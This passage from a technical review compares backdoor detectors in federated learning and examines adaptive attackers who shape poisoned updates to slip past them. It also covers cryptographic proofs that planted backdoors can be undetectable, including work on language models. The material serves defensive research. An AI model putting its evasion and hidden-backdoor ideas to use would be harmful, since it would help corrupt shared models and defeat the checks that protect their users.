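| CIFAR-10 photographs, local | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, blended | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Spoken commands, local | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Spoken commands, blended | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Electricity use, local | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Electricity use, blended | 1.00 | 0.89 |
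| Film reviews, local | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The average score under attack is 0.89, which Xu and colleagues round to about 90%. They add that evasion sometimes made the models easier to detect, but this is true only in comparison with the original MNTD, which had scored 0.92 on local triggers in photographs. The randomised version did worse against the adaptive attacker than it did without one on every task.

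A new random version is quick to train because the defender can reuse the shadow models. For the digit task, the shadow models took about 14 hours to train and the meta-classifier took about two minutes. A federated server would probably need to draw new parameters often, because attackers receive the next global model and can check whether their backdoor got into it. If the detector stayed the same for many rounds, they could gradually learn what it accepts.

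Quan and colleagues tested their detector of client updates against a weaker adaptive attacker, which knows the method but doesn't have the server's detector. The attacker trains a substitute on its own data and shapes its update to pass the substitute. The table shows the AUC after 100 rounds, again with 20 attackers among 100 clients. The last two columns give the number of malicious–honest pairs, out of 1,600, that the detector would rank in the wrong order.

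| Dataset | AUC, ordinary attacker | AUC, adaptive attacker | Wrong pairs, ordinary | Wrong pairs, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.964 | 16 | 58 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.921 | 32 | 126 |
| MNIST | 0.955 | 0.941 | 72 | 94 |

The detector still ranks most updates correctly, but it makes roughly four times as many errors on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Quan and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10 the server could still catch a large majority of the poisoned updates at a false positive rate of 20%. At that rate, it would reject 16 of the 80 honest clients.

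On SVHN, the AUC was unexpectedly higher with adaptive attackers than with ordinary ones after ten rounds (0.991 compared with 0.957) and after 20 (0.999 compared with 0.969). By round 50 it was lower with adaptive attackers, as expected. Quan and colleagues don't explain this. Early on, the attackers' substitute may have differed so much from the server's detector that changing an update to pass the substitute made the server's detector more likely to flag it, or the figures may vary a lot between runs.

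It is hard to tell how strong this attack was. The attackers multiplied their updates by 100, but the paper doesn't say whether they checked the disguise before or after scaling, or whether their backdoors would have worked. Quan and colleagues leave "a much stronger adaptive attacker that only targets the detector" to future work.

### Making evasion harder

Quan and colleagues propose two countermeasures, adversarial training and random detectors, but they don't report results for each separately.

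Adversarial training keeps nothing secret. The defender trains the detector on the worst small change that an attacker could make to each example. In its usual form, the defender chooses the detector's parameters $\phi$ to solve

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_j\ \max_{\lVert \theta' - \theta_j\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(F_\phi(\theta'),\, b_j\big),$$

where $\theta_j$ is a training example with label $b_j$, $F_\phi$ is the detector, $L$ is its loss and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The formula that Quan and colleagues print applies the detector to the unchanged example $\theta_j$, so the search for a worst case has no effect. It also sums only over benign examples, although an evader alters malicious ones. Both are probably slips in the notation.

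This protection also makes the detector flag more honest clients. In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker can lower $x$ by up to 1. If the defender trains against that change, the known attack is in effect centred at 3 instead of 4, and the best boundary moves from 2 to 1.5. The detector catches more disguised attacks, but the share of honest clients it flags rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. An attacker who can change the update by more than $\epsilon$ may still evade the detector.

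A server can hide some of a detector's parameters from the attacker by randomizing them. In Quan and colleagues' method, the server sets part of each detector to random values, trains the detector on noisy examples, and combines the outputs of several detectors. They argue that an update is unlikely to fool all of them. However, combining many detectors makes the result more predictable. If a single random detector's score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average score of 100 independent detectors has a standard deviation of only 0.2/√100 = 0.02. An attacker with similar data could train its own 100 detectors and get nearly the same average as the server. Randomness therefore protects the server best when the detectors differ greatly and the attacker can't imitate how the server trained them.

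Some detectors, such as Li and colleagues' autoencoder, set the threshold only after the updates arrive, so an attacker can't know it in advance. The attacker can still compute the reconstruction error of its own update, make it as low as possible, and estimate the threshold by simulating honest clients. If the threshold is the mean error, colluding attackers can also raise it by submitting extreme updates, as in the earlier example where ten extreme attackers let 20 others pass.

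### Attackers that imitate honest distances

Götz and colleagues tested Sibai against attackers who knew that it measures Euclidean and cosine distances from the global model. While planting the backdoor, these attackers trained their models to keep one of the distances small. They did not train against Sibai's own networks, so this test was easier for Sibai than the one that defeated the original MNTD was for MNTD.

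The *Supplementary Material for Sibai* reports 180 such tests, one for each combination of the five attacks, two distances, two levels of poisoning and nine strengths of disguise. Each row of the table covers 45 tests with nine malicious models each, or 405 malicious models in total. "Little" means 4–16% poisoned data for the backdoors and 40% for random label flipping. The last column leaves out edge-case inputs, which even a clean model often misclassifies.

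| Distance the attacker kept small | Poisoned data | Malicious models missed | Fewest caught in one test | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Half | 0 | 9 of 9 | 1.1% |
| Cosine | Little | 8 | 6 of 9 | 1.1% |
| Euclidean | Half | 0 | 9 of 9 | 1.1% |
| Euclidean | Little | 14 | 7 of 9 | 6.0% |

Götz and colleagues consider the combination of Euclidean distance and little poisoned data the hardest for Sibai, and it produced misses in more tests than any other combination. The lowest single result, 6 of 9, came from blended patterns with the strongest cosine disguise. Those attackers had trained their models so heavily to look normal that they hardly planted a backdoor.

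The attack success rates stayed low throughout, but the missed models still reduced accuracy. In one test with Euclidean disguise, two malicious models went undetected and the global model's accuracy fell by 9.3%. In another, it fell by 8.4% with a single missed model. Götz and colleagues call the effect on accuracy minimal, but these drops seem too large for that description.

Sibai's training set included attackers who kept each of these distances small, so the tests don't show how well it would detect a disguise that was not in its training set. In all of those training examples, 40% or 50% of the attacker's data was poisoned. Sibai caught every disguised attacker who poisoned 50% of their data, and missed only attackers who poisoned less. For backdoors, the training set included no disguised attackers with little poisoned data.

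Sibai flagged no honest client in any of the 180 tests. But Götz and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, and the attack success rates are often identical from test to test, so the honest models were probably the same each time. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how often Sibai would flag other honest models.

### Using many measures at once

In 2023, Krauß and Dmitrienko, who later designed Sibai with Götz, built MESAS, an unsupervised detector meant to catch adaptive attackers. MESAS applies several measures to each update, so an attacker has to satisfy all of them and still plant a working backdoor. This is difficult because improving an update on one measure can make it worse on another.

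Suppose a server expects updates close to (1, 0), and an attacker's backdoor needs a second parameter of 0.6. The update (1, 0.6) has a length of 1.17 and a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the expected update. The attacker can restore the length to 1 by sending (0.8, 0.6), but the cosine similarity falls to 0.80. Sending (6, 0.6) raises the cosine similarity to 0.995, but the length increases to 6.03. A server that checks both length and cosine similarity detects either altered update.

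If an update had only two parameters, its length and angle would almost completely determine it. A real update has millions, so many different updates share the same length and angle, and some may carry a backdoor. Measuring more properties leaves the attacker fewer options, but a fixed list of measures can't exclude them all.

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS with nine backdoors and three datasets. They report that it consistently detected even strong adaptive attackers, and call it the first defence robust against them. As with Sibai, the system's own designers ran the tests. The supplement's adaptive tests cover only Sibai, so we can't tell from them whether labelled training made it harder to evade than MESAS. The two systems also overlap in method, because Sibai feeds many distances into its classifier. Labels can help a designer decide how to combine the measures, but training on them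 also produces a fixed rule that an attacker can try to copy.

### Proofs that detection can be intractable

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proved that one version of backdoor detection is NP-hard. In it, the defender has a suspect network $f$ and a clean reference function $g$, and must decide whether the two give the same output for every input in $[0,1]^n$. Any difference counts as a backdoor.

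The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task is to decide whether some combination of yes-or-no settings meets a list of conditions, each involving three settings. With 100 settings there are about $10^{30}$ combinations. Such a proof builds a network that outputs zero except near a combination that meets every condition. Checking whether this network equals one that always outputs zero then solves the 3-SAT problem. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

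The result covers the worst case and assumes the detector must always be right. Real attackers may never produce networks as hard to check as those in the proof, and a detector can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. A federated server also has no clean reference function for a client's model. If the server used the previous global model as the reference, every honest client that had learned anything would fail the test. The server has to separate harmful differences from ordinary ones, and the proposition doesn't address that problem.

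*Attack of the Tails* also proves that if a model has an adversarial example (an input changed slightly so that the model answers wrongly), then changing the model's weights can give it a backdoor. Defending against backdoors is therefore at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. The theorem requires the matrix of a layer's activations to have full row rank. If each row holds the activations for one example, the layer needs at least as many neurons as there are examples, and many layers have fewer.

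Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a stronger result about detection when a user hands all training to a malicious party. In their first construction, the backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only query the model can't efficiently tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

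The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The malicious party uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers used in training. The proof covers certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, not neural networks in general. Both constructions rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

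"Undetectable" here means that for any efficient test, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by at most a negligible amount $\varepsilon$. If $u$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \int_0^1 (u + \varepsilon)\,du = \tfrac12 + \varepsilon ,$$

so the detector does practically no better than guessing. Labelled examples wouldn't help either. A defender who knew the construction could make thousands of clean and backdoored models and train a meta-classifier on them, but that meta-classifier would itself be an efficient test, and the proof covers all of those.

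The theorem doesn't apply to every backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If ordinary training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from those labels, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. If the trigger rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

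Kaneko's experiments on four language models agree with this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the secret rule rose together when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has example inputs that trigger the backdoor, which a federated server normally lacks.

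A malicious client controls its random numbers and the weights it returns, as well as its labels, so it could in principle use the methods that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. But a federated server averages the returned weights with those of other clients instead of adopting one party's finished model, so a cryptographic backdoor would have to keep working after the averaging.

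## Which kind of detector catches more, and at what cost in false alarms?

In 2022, Quan and colleagues tested all three kinds of detector in one experiment on CIFAR-10. They compared their supervised detector with seven baselines: plain averaging, Krum, the median of each parameter, a geometric median called RFA, a similarity-based method called CONTRA, a validation-based method, and Li and colleagues' clean-only autoencoder. Training ran for 1,000 rounds with 100 clients, and the share of attackers ranged from 1% to 100%. When that share exceeded 30%, the backdoor got past every baseline. Quan and colleagues report that their detector reduced the attack success rate by 90%.

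The results for the highest shares of attackers are less impressive than they look. Krum and the two medians need an honest majority, so they were bound to fail once attackers outnumbered honest clients. Their failure when attackers made up between 30% and 50% of clients is more informative. With 100% attackers, a perfect detector rejects every client, which keeps the backdoor out but also stops the global model from learning.

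If *FedGuard* (2025), another classifier trained on labelled shadow models, rejects every client in a round, the server instead accepts the one with the smallest mean squared error. This lets training continue after a round of false alarms, but if all the clients were malicious, one attacker's model makes up the whole average. With 70% attackers and ten clients per round, about 3% of rounds would contain only attackers.

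Quan and colleagues measured how often the backdoor worked under each defence, but gave detection scores only for their own detector. The experiment therefore supports the claim that supervised detection stopped more backdoors, but not that it raised fewer false alarms. Accuracy on clean images was similar for all the methods except CONTRA, which became unstable when there were many attackers. However, a detector could wrongly exclude many honest clients without lowering accuracy if the remaining clients hold similar data.

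### Sibai and its eight rivals

Götz and colleagues claim that Sibai beats eight recent defences on F1 score, preventing poisoning, and consistency across scenarios. The eight are MESAS, Krum, Multi-Krum, FoolsGold, FLTrust, trimmed mean, trimmed median and HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FLAME uses. None of them is a classifier trained on labelled models. FLTrust uses clean data held by the server, and the others compare the clients' models without it.

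According to the *Supplementary Material for Sibai*, Sibai's F1 score on mildly skewed data was 1.00 in nine tests and 0.94 in the tenth. Its lowest score against disguised attackers was 0.80. These scores are high, but Sibai's lead over rival methods depends on what those methods could have scored in the same setup.

Krum normally keeps one model per round. In a round with 11 honest and nine malicious models, it discards ten honest models even if the one it keeps is honest, so its F1 score can't exceed 18/28, or 0.64. A detector that flagged all 20 models would score 0.62. If the supplement's setting of 0.3 for Multi-Krum means that it keeps six of the 20 models, its highest possible score is 18/23, or 0.78. These limits reflect a real drawback, since both methods discard honest updates, but they also mean that beating Krum on F1 is weak evidence of how well a detector recognises poisoning.

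The number of attackers also put some rival methods at a disadvantage. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so it does not hold with $f = 9$ and $n = 20$, where the two sides are equal. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Götz and colleagues trimmed 5% at each end, which is one value out of 20, so at least seven of the nine malicious values stayed in every average. Trimming nine values at each end would have left only two, so no setting suits this method well, but 5% gave it almost no chance of working.

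FLTrust is also hard to score because it gives clients weights and doesn't label any of them as malicious. To calculate an F1 score, Götz and colleagues counted every client with a weight below 0.09 as rejected. They chose this threshold after seeing that obviously malicious models got 0.08 or less, and they acknowledge that another threshold would change the score. It is unclear from the supplement whether the weights are raw trust scores or shares of the total. If they are shares, at most 11 clients can reach 0.09, because 12 would add up to more than 1. The 11 honest clients would then need almost equal weights for FLTrust to avoid false alarms. In the earlier example with seven clients, the same rule would reject the honest client with unusual data (3.5% of the weight) and keep the attacker (15.4%).

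Attack success rate is a fairer measure for FLTrust and the two trimming methods because it doesn't require them to label clients. MESAS is the most useful competing method for comparing detection because it does label clients and is designed to withstand adaptive attackers.

Whichever measure is used, Sibai also had the advantage of training on examples of all five attacks in the tests, while the competing unsupervised detectors had no examples. Quan and colleagues' comparison is somewhat fairer in this respect, since they trained on one trigger and tested on another. In both cases, however, the people who designed the supervised detector also set up the competing detectors.

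### Running time

The supplement also gives the time each defence took to process a round of 20 models.

| Defence | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Trimmed median | 0.03 |
| FoolsGold | 0.17 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.61 |
| Sibai | 5.27 |
| Krum | 5.61 |
| Multi-Krum | 5.70 |
| FLTrust | 25.8 |
| MESAS | 37.25 |

Götz and colleagues left a tenth defence, Auror, out of their other experiments because it took 12 hours.

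Once trained, Sibai is about seven times as fast as MESAS, saving about 32 seconds per round. But its training took 23 hours and 40 minutes, so it would take roughly 2,700 rounds to make up for that time.

The timings depend heavily on the code as well as the method. Krum and HDBSCAN both compare every pair of models, yet Krum took about 30 times as long. According to Zhang and colleagues, Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of clients, so it would take about 25 times as long with 100 clients as with 20. Sibai can compare each client with the global model only, in which case the same increase in clients should make it take about five times as long.

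### False alarms when nobody is attacking

A test without attackers is a simple way to measure false alarms, because every client the detector flags is honest. Dou and colleagues ran such a test on five datasets when they compared their unsupervised detector, SafeFL-CL, with several others. The table also shows their CIFAR-10 results when 30% of the clients used a distributed trigger. The table swaps the two error rates for that test because the paper appears to have mislabelled them.

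| Detector | Honest clients flagged, no attack (five datasets) | Attackers caught, distributed trigger | Honest clients flagged, distributed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 35–44% | 93% | 23% |
| FLDetector | 32–48% | 85% | 9% |
| FLTrust | 11–25% | 79% | 20% |
| DeepSight | 0–8% | 100% | 17% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 3–14% | 100% | 0% |
| SafeFL-CL | 0–2% | 100% | 0% |

FLTrust is the only detector in the table that uses clean server-held data. It caught the smallest share of attackers and flagged more honest clients than three of the unsupervised detectors in both settings. Clean examples evidently don't guarantee better detection, but turning FLTrust into a detector may put it at a disadvantage here as well.

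The same detector can have a very different false positive rate when another laboratory tests it. In Dou and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, which included no attack, BackdoorIndicator flagged 5% of honest clients. Its designers later compared it with Coward in tests that included attackers, and it flagged between 23% and 35% of honest clients on the same dataset. The tests also differed in client data, number of clients per round and training settings. Comparing a false positive rate from a paper on supervised detection with one from a paper on unsupervised detection therefore can't show which kind is better.

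### How many alarms are right

Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, it catches 19 on average and flags four of the 80 honest clients, so about 83% of its alarms are correct. With one attacker among 100 clients, it makes on average 0.95 correct alarms and 4.95 false ones, so only about 16% are correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the updates is malicious, the share of alarms that are right, known as precision, is

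$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

The table applies this to 100,000 updates. The first row has the same share of attackers as Sibai's simulated federations. The last has 0.1%, the largest share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning in a large federation.

| Malicious updates | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | F1 score |
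|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 42,750 | 2,750 | 94% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 19,000 | 4,000 | 83% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 0.04 |

The detector is equally good in every row, but its F1 score falls from 0.94 to 0.04. An F1 score from an experiment where nearly half the clients are malicious therefore gives almost no idea of the score in a federation where attackers are rare. AUC doesn't depend on the share of attackers, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that produce too many false alarms to be usable.

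If 1% of updates are malicious, this detector would need a false positive rate of about 1% for half its alarms to be right. If 0.1% are malicious, it would need a rate of about 0.1%. Few experiments are large enough to confirm rates this low. Sibai flagged no honest models in its ten tests on mildly skewed data, which involved about 110 honest models if each test had 11. Even if all of these were independent, a detector with a false positive rate of 2.7% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. With that false positive rate, 1% of updates malicious and a true positive rate of 0.95, about three in four alarms would be false.

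Testing more honest models is the most direct way to find out. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, a designer would need about 3,000 honest updates with no false alarms. These would have to come from clients with varied data, since 3,000 runs of the same few clients would mainly show how consistent the detector is.

A server can also choose its threshold to limit false alarms. *SD-CSFL* (2026) does this with conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds by rank. It scores synthetic examples, sets the threshold at a percentile of their scores and adapts it during training. Suppose the server has 99 benign scores and flags any update that scores above the 95th-lowest. The score of a new honest update is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them, and five of these are above the threshold, so the false positive rate is 5%.

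This works for any scoring method, including a supervised classifier, and for any shape of distribution, but it assumes that honest clients' scores behave like those of the calibration examples. If the synthetic examples don't imitate a client with only two classes, the 5% limit doesn't apply to that client. A lower limit needs more examples. The server needs at least 99 scores to set a limit of 1%, and at least 999 for 0.1%.

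### Whom false alarms exclude

False alarms do more harm when they keep falling on the same clients. If they were random, a rate of 5% would matter little, because each honest client would lose about one round in 20 and the other 19 would usually make up for it. But a client's data often stay much the same from round to round, so a detector that wrongly flags its update once will probably do so again. In the example with 80 honest clients, the four false alarms could be the same four clients every round, and the global model would then learn nothing from them.

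Those clients are likely to have unusual data. *BoBa* (2024) tries to distinguish unusual data from attacks. It estimates each client's data distribution and groups similar clients, and the server looks for backdoors by voting. This could protect an honest client with only 3s and 8s if other clients have similar data, but a client whose data resemble nobody else's would presumably be harder to protect.

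Overall accuracy can hide the harm from false alarms. Suppose 5% of users have unusual handwriting, and excluding their updates lowers the model's accuracy on it from 90% to 50%. If accuracy for everyone else stays the same, overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points. An engineer could easily accept that drop in exchange for better security.

Permanently banning flagged clients makes false alarms more harmful. Even if false alarms were random and independent, a rate of 5% per round would give an honest client a 64% chance of being banned within 20 rounds. Dou and colleagues therefore have the server ignore a flagged model for that round only. They point out that an attacker may also behave honestly in some rounds, so a single decision doesn't reliably show whether a client is malicious.

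Supervised detectors could reduce these errors if their benign shadow models cover unusual clients. A fair comparison would report false alarms separately for ordinary clients and for those with rare classes, little data or slow devices.

### Independent benchmarks and their limits

Zhang and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 17 defences against 15 attacks. They ran each combination on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two levels of data heterogeneity, for 2,040 settings in total. The defences include Krum, DeepSight, FLAME and FLTrust, but none is a classifier trained on labelled benign and malicious models, so the benchmark can't be used to check the findings of Quan and colleagues or Götz and colleagues.

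*BackFed* (2025) standardises tests of backdoor attacks on image and language models. Its modular code lets researchers add new attacks and defences. Independent researchers could use a common framework like this to compare a supervised detector with unsupervised and clean-only detectors, using the same clients, attacks and share of attackers.

A shared benchmark would also help with problems that Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, found in 50 papers on defences. (Khan and two of the others also built SABRE-FL.) They estimate that:

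- about 30% of the papers test only on MNIST, where even an undefended model may resist an attack
- about half use clients with similar data
- about 40% use a training algorithm that converges slowly, which gives attackers more time
- only 24% test federations with very many clients, such as phones
- about 40% use simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels
- only 4% report how well the model works for individual clients.

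The last figure means most of these papers could miss the damage to users with uncommon handwriting. Quan and colleagues, too, report only overall accuracy on clean images.

Khan and colleagues consider simple attacks weak and recommend testing with attacks tailored to the defence. But in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, random noise and sign flipping were among the most damaging untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, while subtler attacks did more damage on MNIST. A test therefore needs both simple and subtle attacks, because a detector tuned only against subtle ones might miss a simple one.

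Whether a detector works can depend on the number of clients. Khan and colleagues trained a model on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 342,477 users as clients. The server picked 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds. The average user took part 0.22 times, so most never took part and very few did twice. FLDetector relies on each client's past updates and would rarely have any to use here. A supervised detector that judges one update at a time doesn't have this problem.

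In the same federation, Khan and colleagues found that the attack had no effect even on plain averaging. A detector could look completely successful in that test without catching any attackers. Experiments on large federations therefore need to include a run without a defence and report detection rates as well as the global model's accuracy.

### Combining detectors

In the earlier example with two features, a trained classifier flagged updates with $x$ above 2. It accepted an honest client with unusual data at (0, 4), but it missed new attacks at (0, 6) and (−6, 0). Suppose the server also rejects any update more than 5 from the honest centre. It then catches both new attacks and still accepts the unusual client. The distance limit can be set this wide because the classifier catches the attacks closer to the centre.

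Quan and colleagues' comparison with the seven baselines used a combination of this kind, with the server applying both their detector and its distance limit of 20. Every baseline had the same limit, so the limit doesn't explain why their detector did better. But the experiment doesn't separate the detector's contribution from the limit's.

Combining two detectors can raise or lower the number of false alarms, depending on the rule used to combine them. Suppose each detector has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and their errors are independent.

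| Server rejects an update if | True positive rate | False positive rate | Alarms that are right, 1% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone flags it | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| Either of the two flags it | 99.75% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Both flag it | 90.25% | 0.25% | 78% |

When attackers are rare, requiring both detectors to flag a client can usefully reduce false alarms, but only if the detectors make different mistakes, and they may well make the same ones. If both tend to flag clients with rare data, they will flag the same honest clients and the false positive rate will stay near 5%. A supervised classifier and a distance measure may disagree more often than two distance measures do, which is a reason to pair them, but an operator would have to measure this on real honest updates. Requiring agreement also means that an attacker has to evade only one of the two.

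Clipping works better alongside a detector in this respect, because it limits the damage from a missed update without excluding any clients. Clipping stopped the backdoors that DeepSight's unsupervised filter missed. A supervised detector should benefit similarly, since clipping doesn't depend on how the server selects updates. However, a backdoor trained through small updates could still build up over many rounds.

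Zhang and colleagues agree that recent defences have improved by combining methods, but warn that too many parts and settings can make a defence less robust and generalisable. FLAME, for example, has a cluster size, a clipping limit and a noise level, and a trained detector would add its own threshold and training set. An operator would have to recheck all of these when the clients or the model changed.

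Even a combined defence will miss some updates over a long training run. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (2022) calls the result backdoor leakage, in which small errors accumulate until a continuously trained model contains the backdoor. If an attacker sends one poisoned update per round and the detector catches 95%, about ten get through in 200 rounds. The paper proposes training two models in parallel. One has no defence, so it can learn from honest clients whom a filter would reject and perform well on the main task. Its predictions are not safe to use alone, so the system must also maintain the second model.
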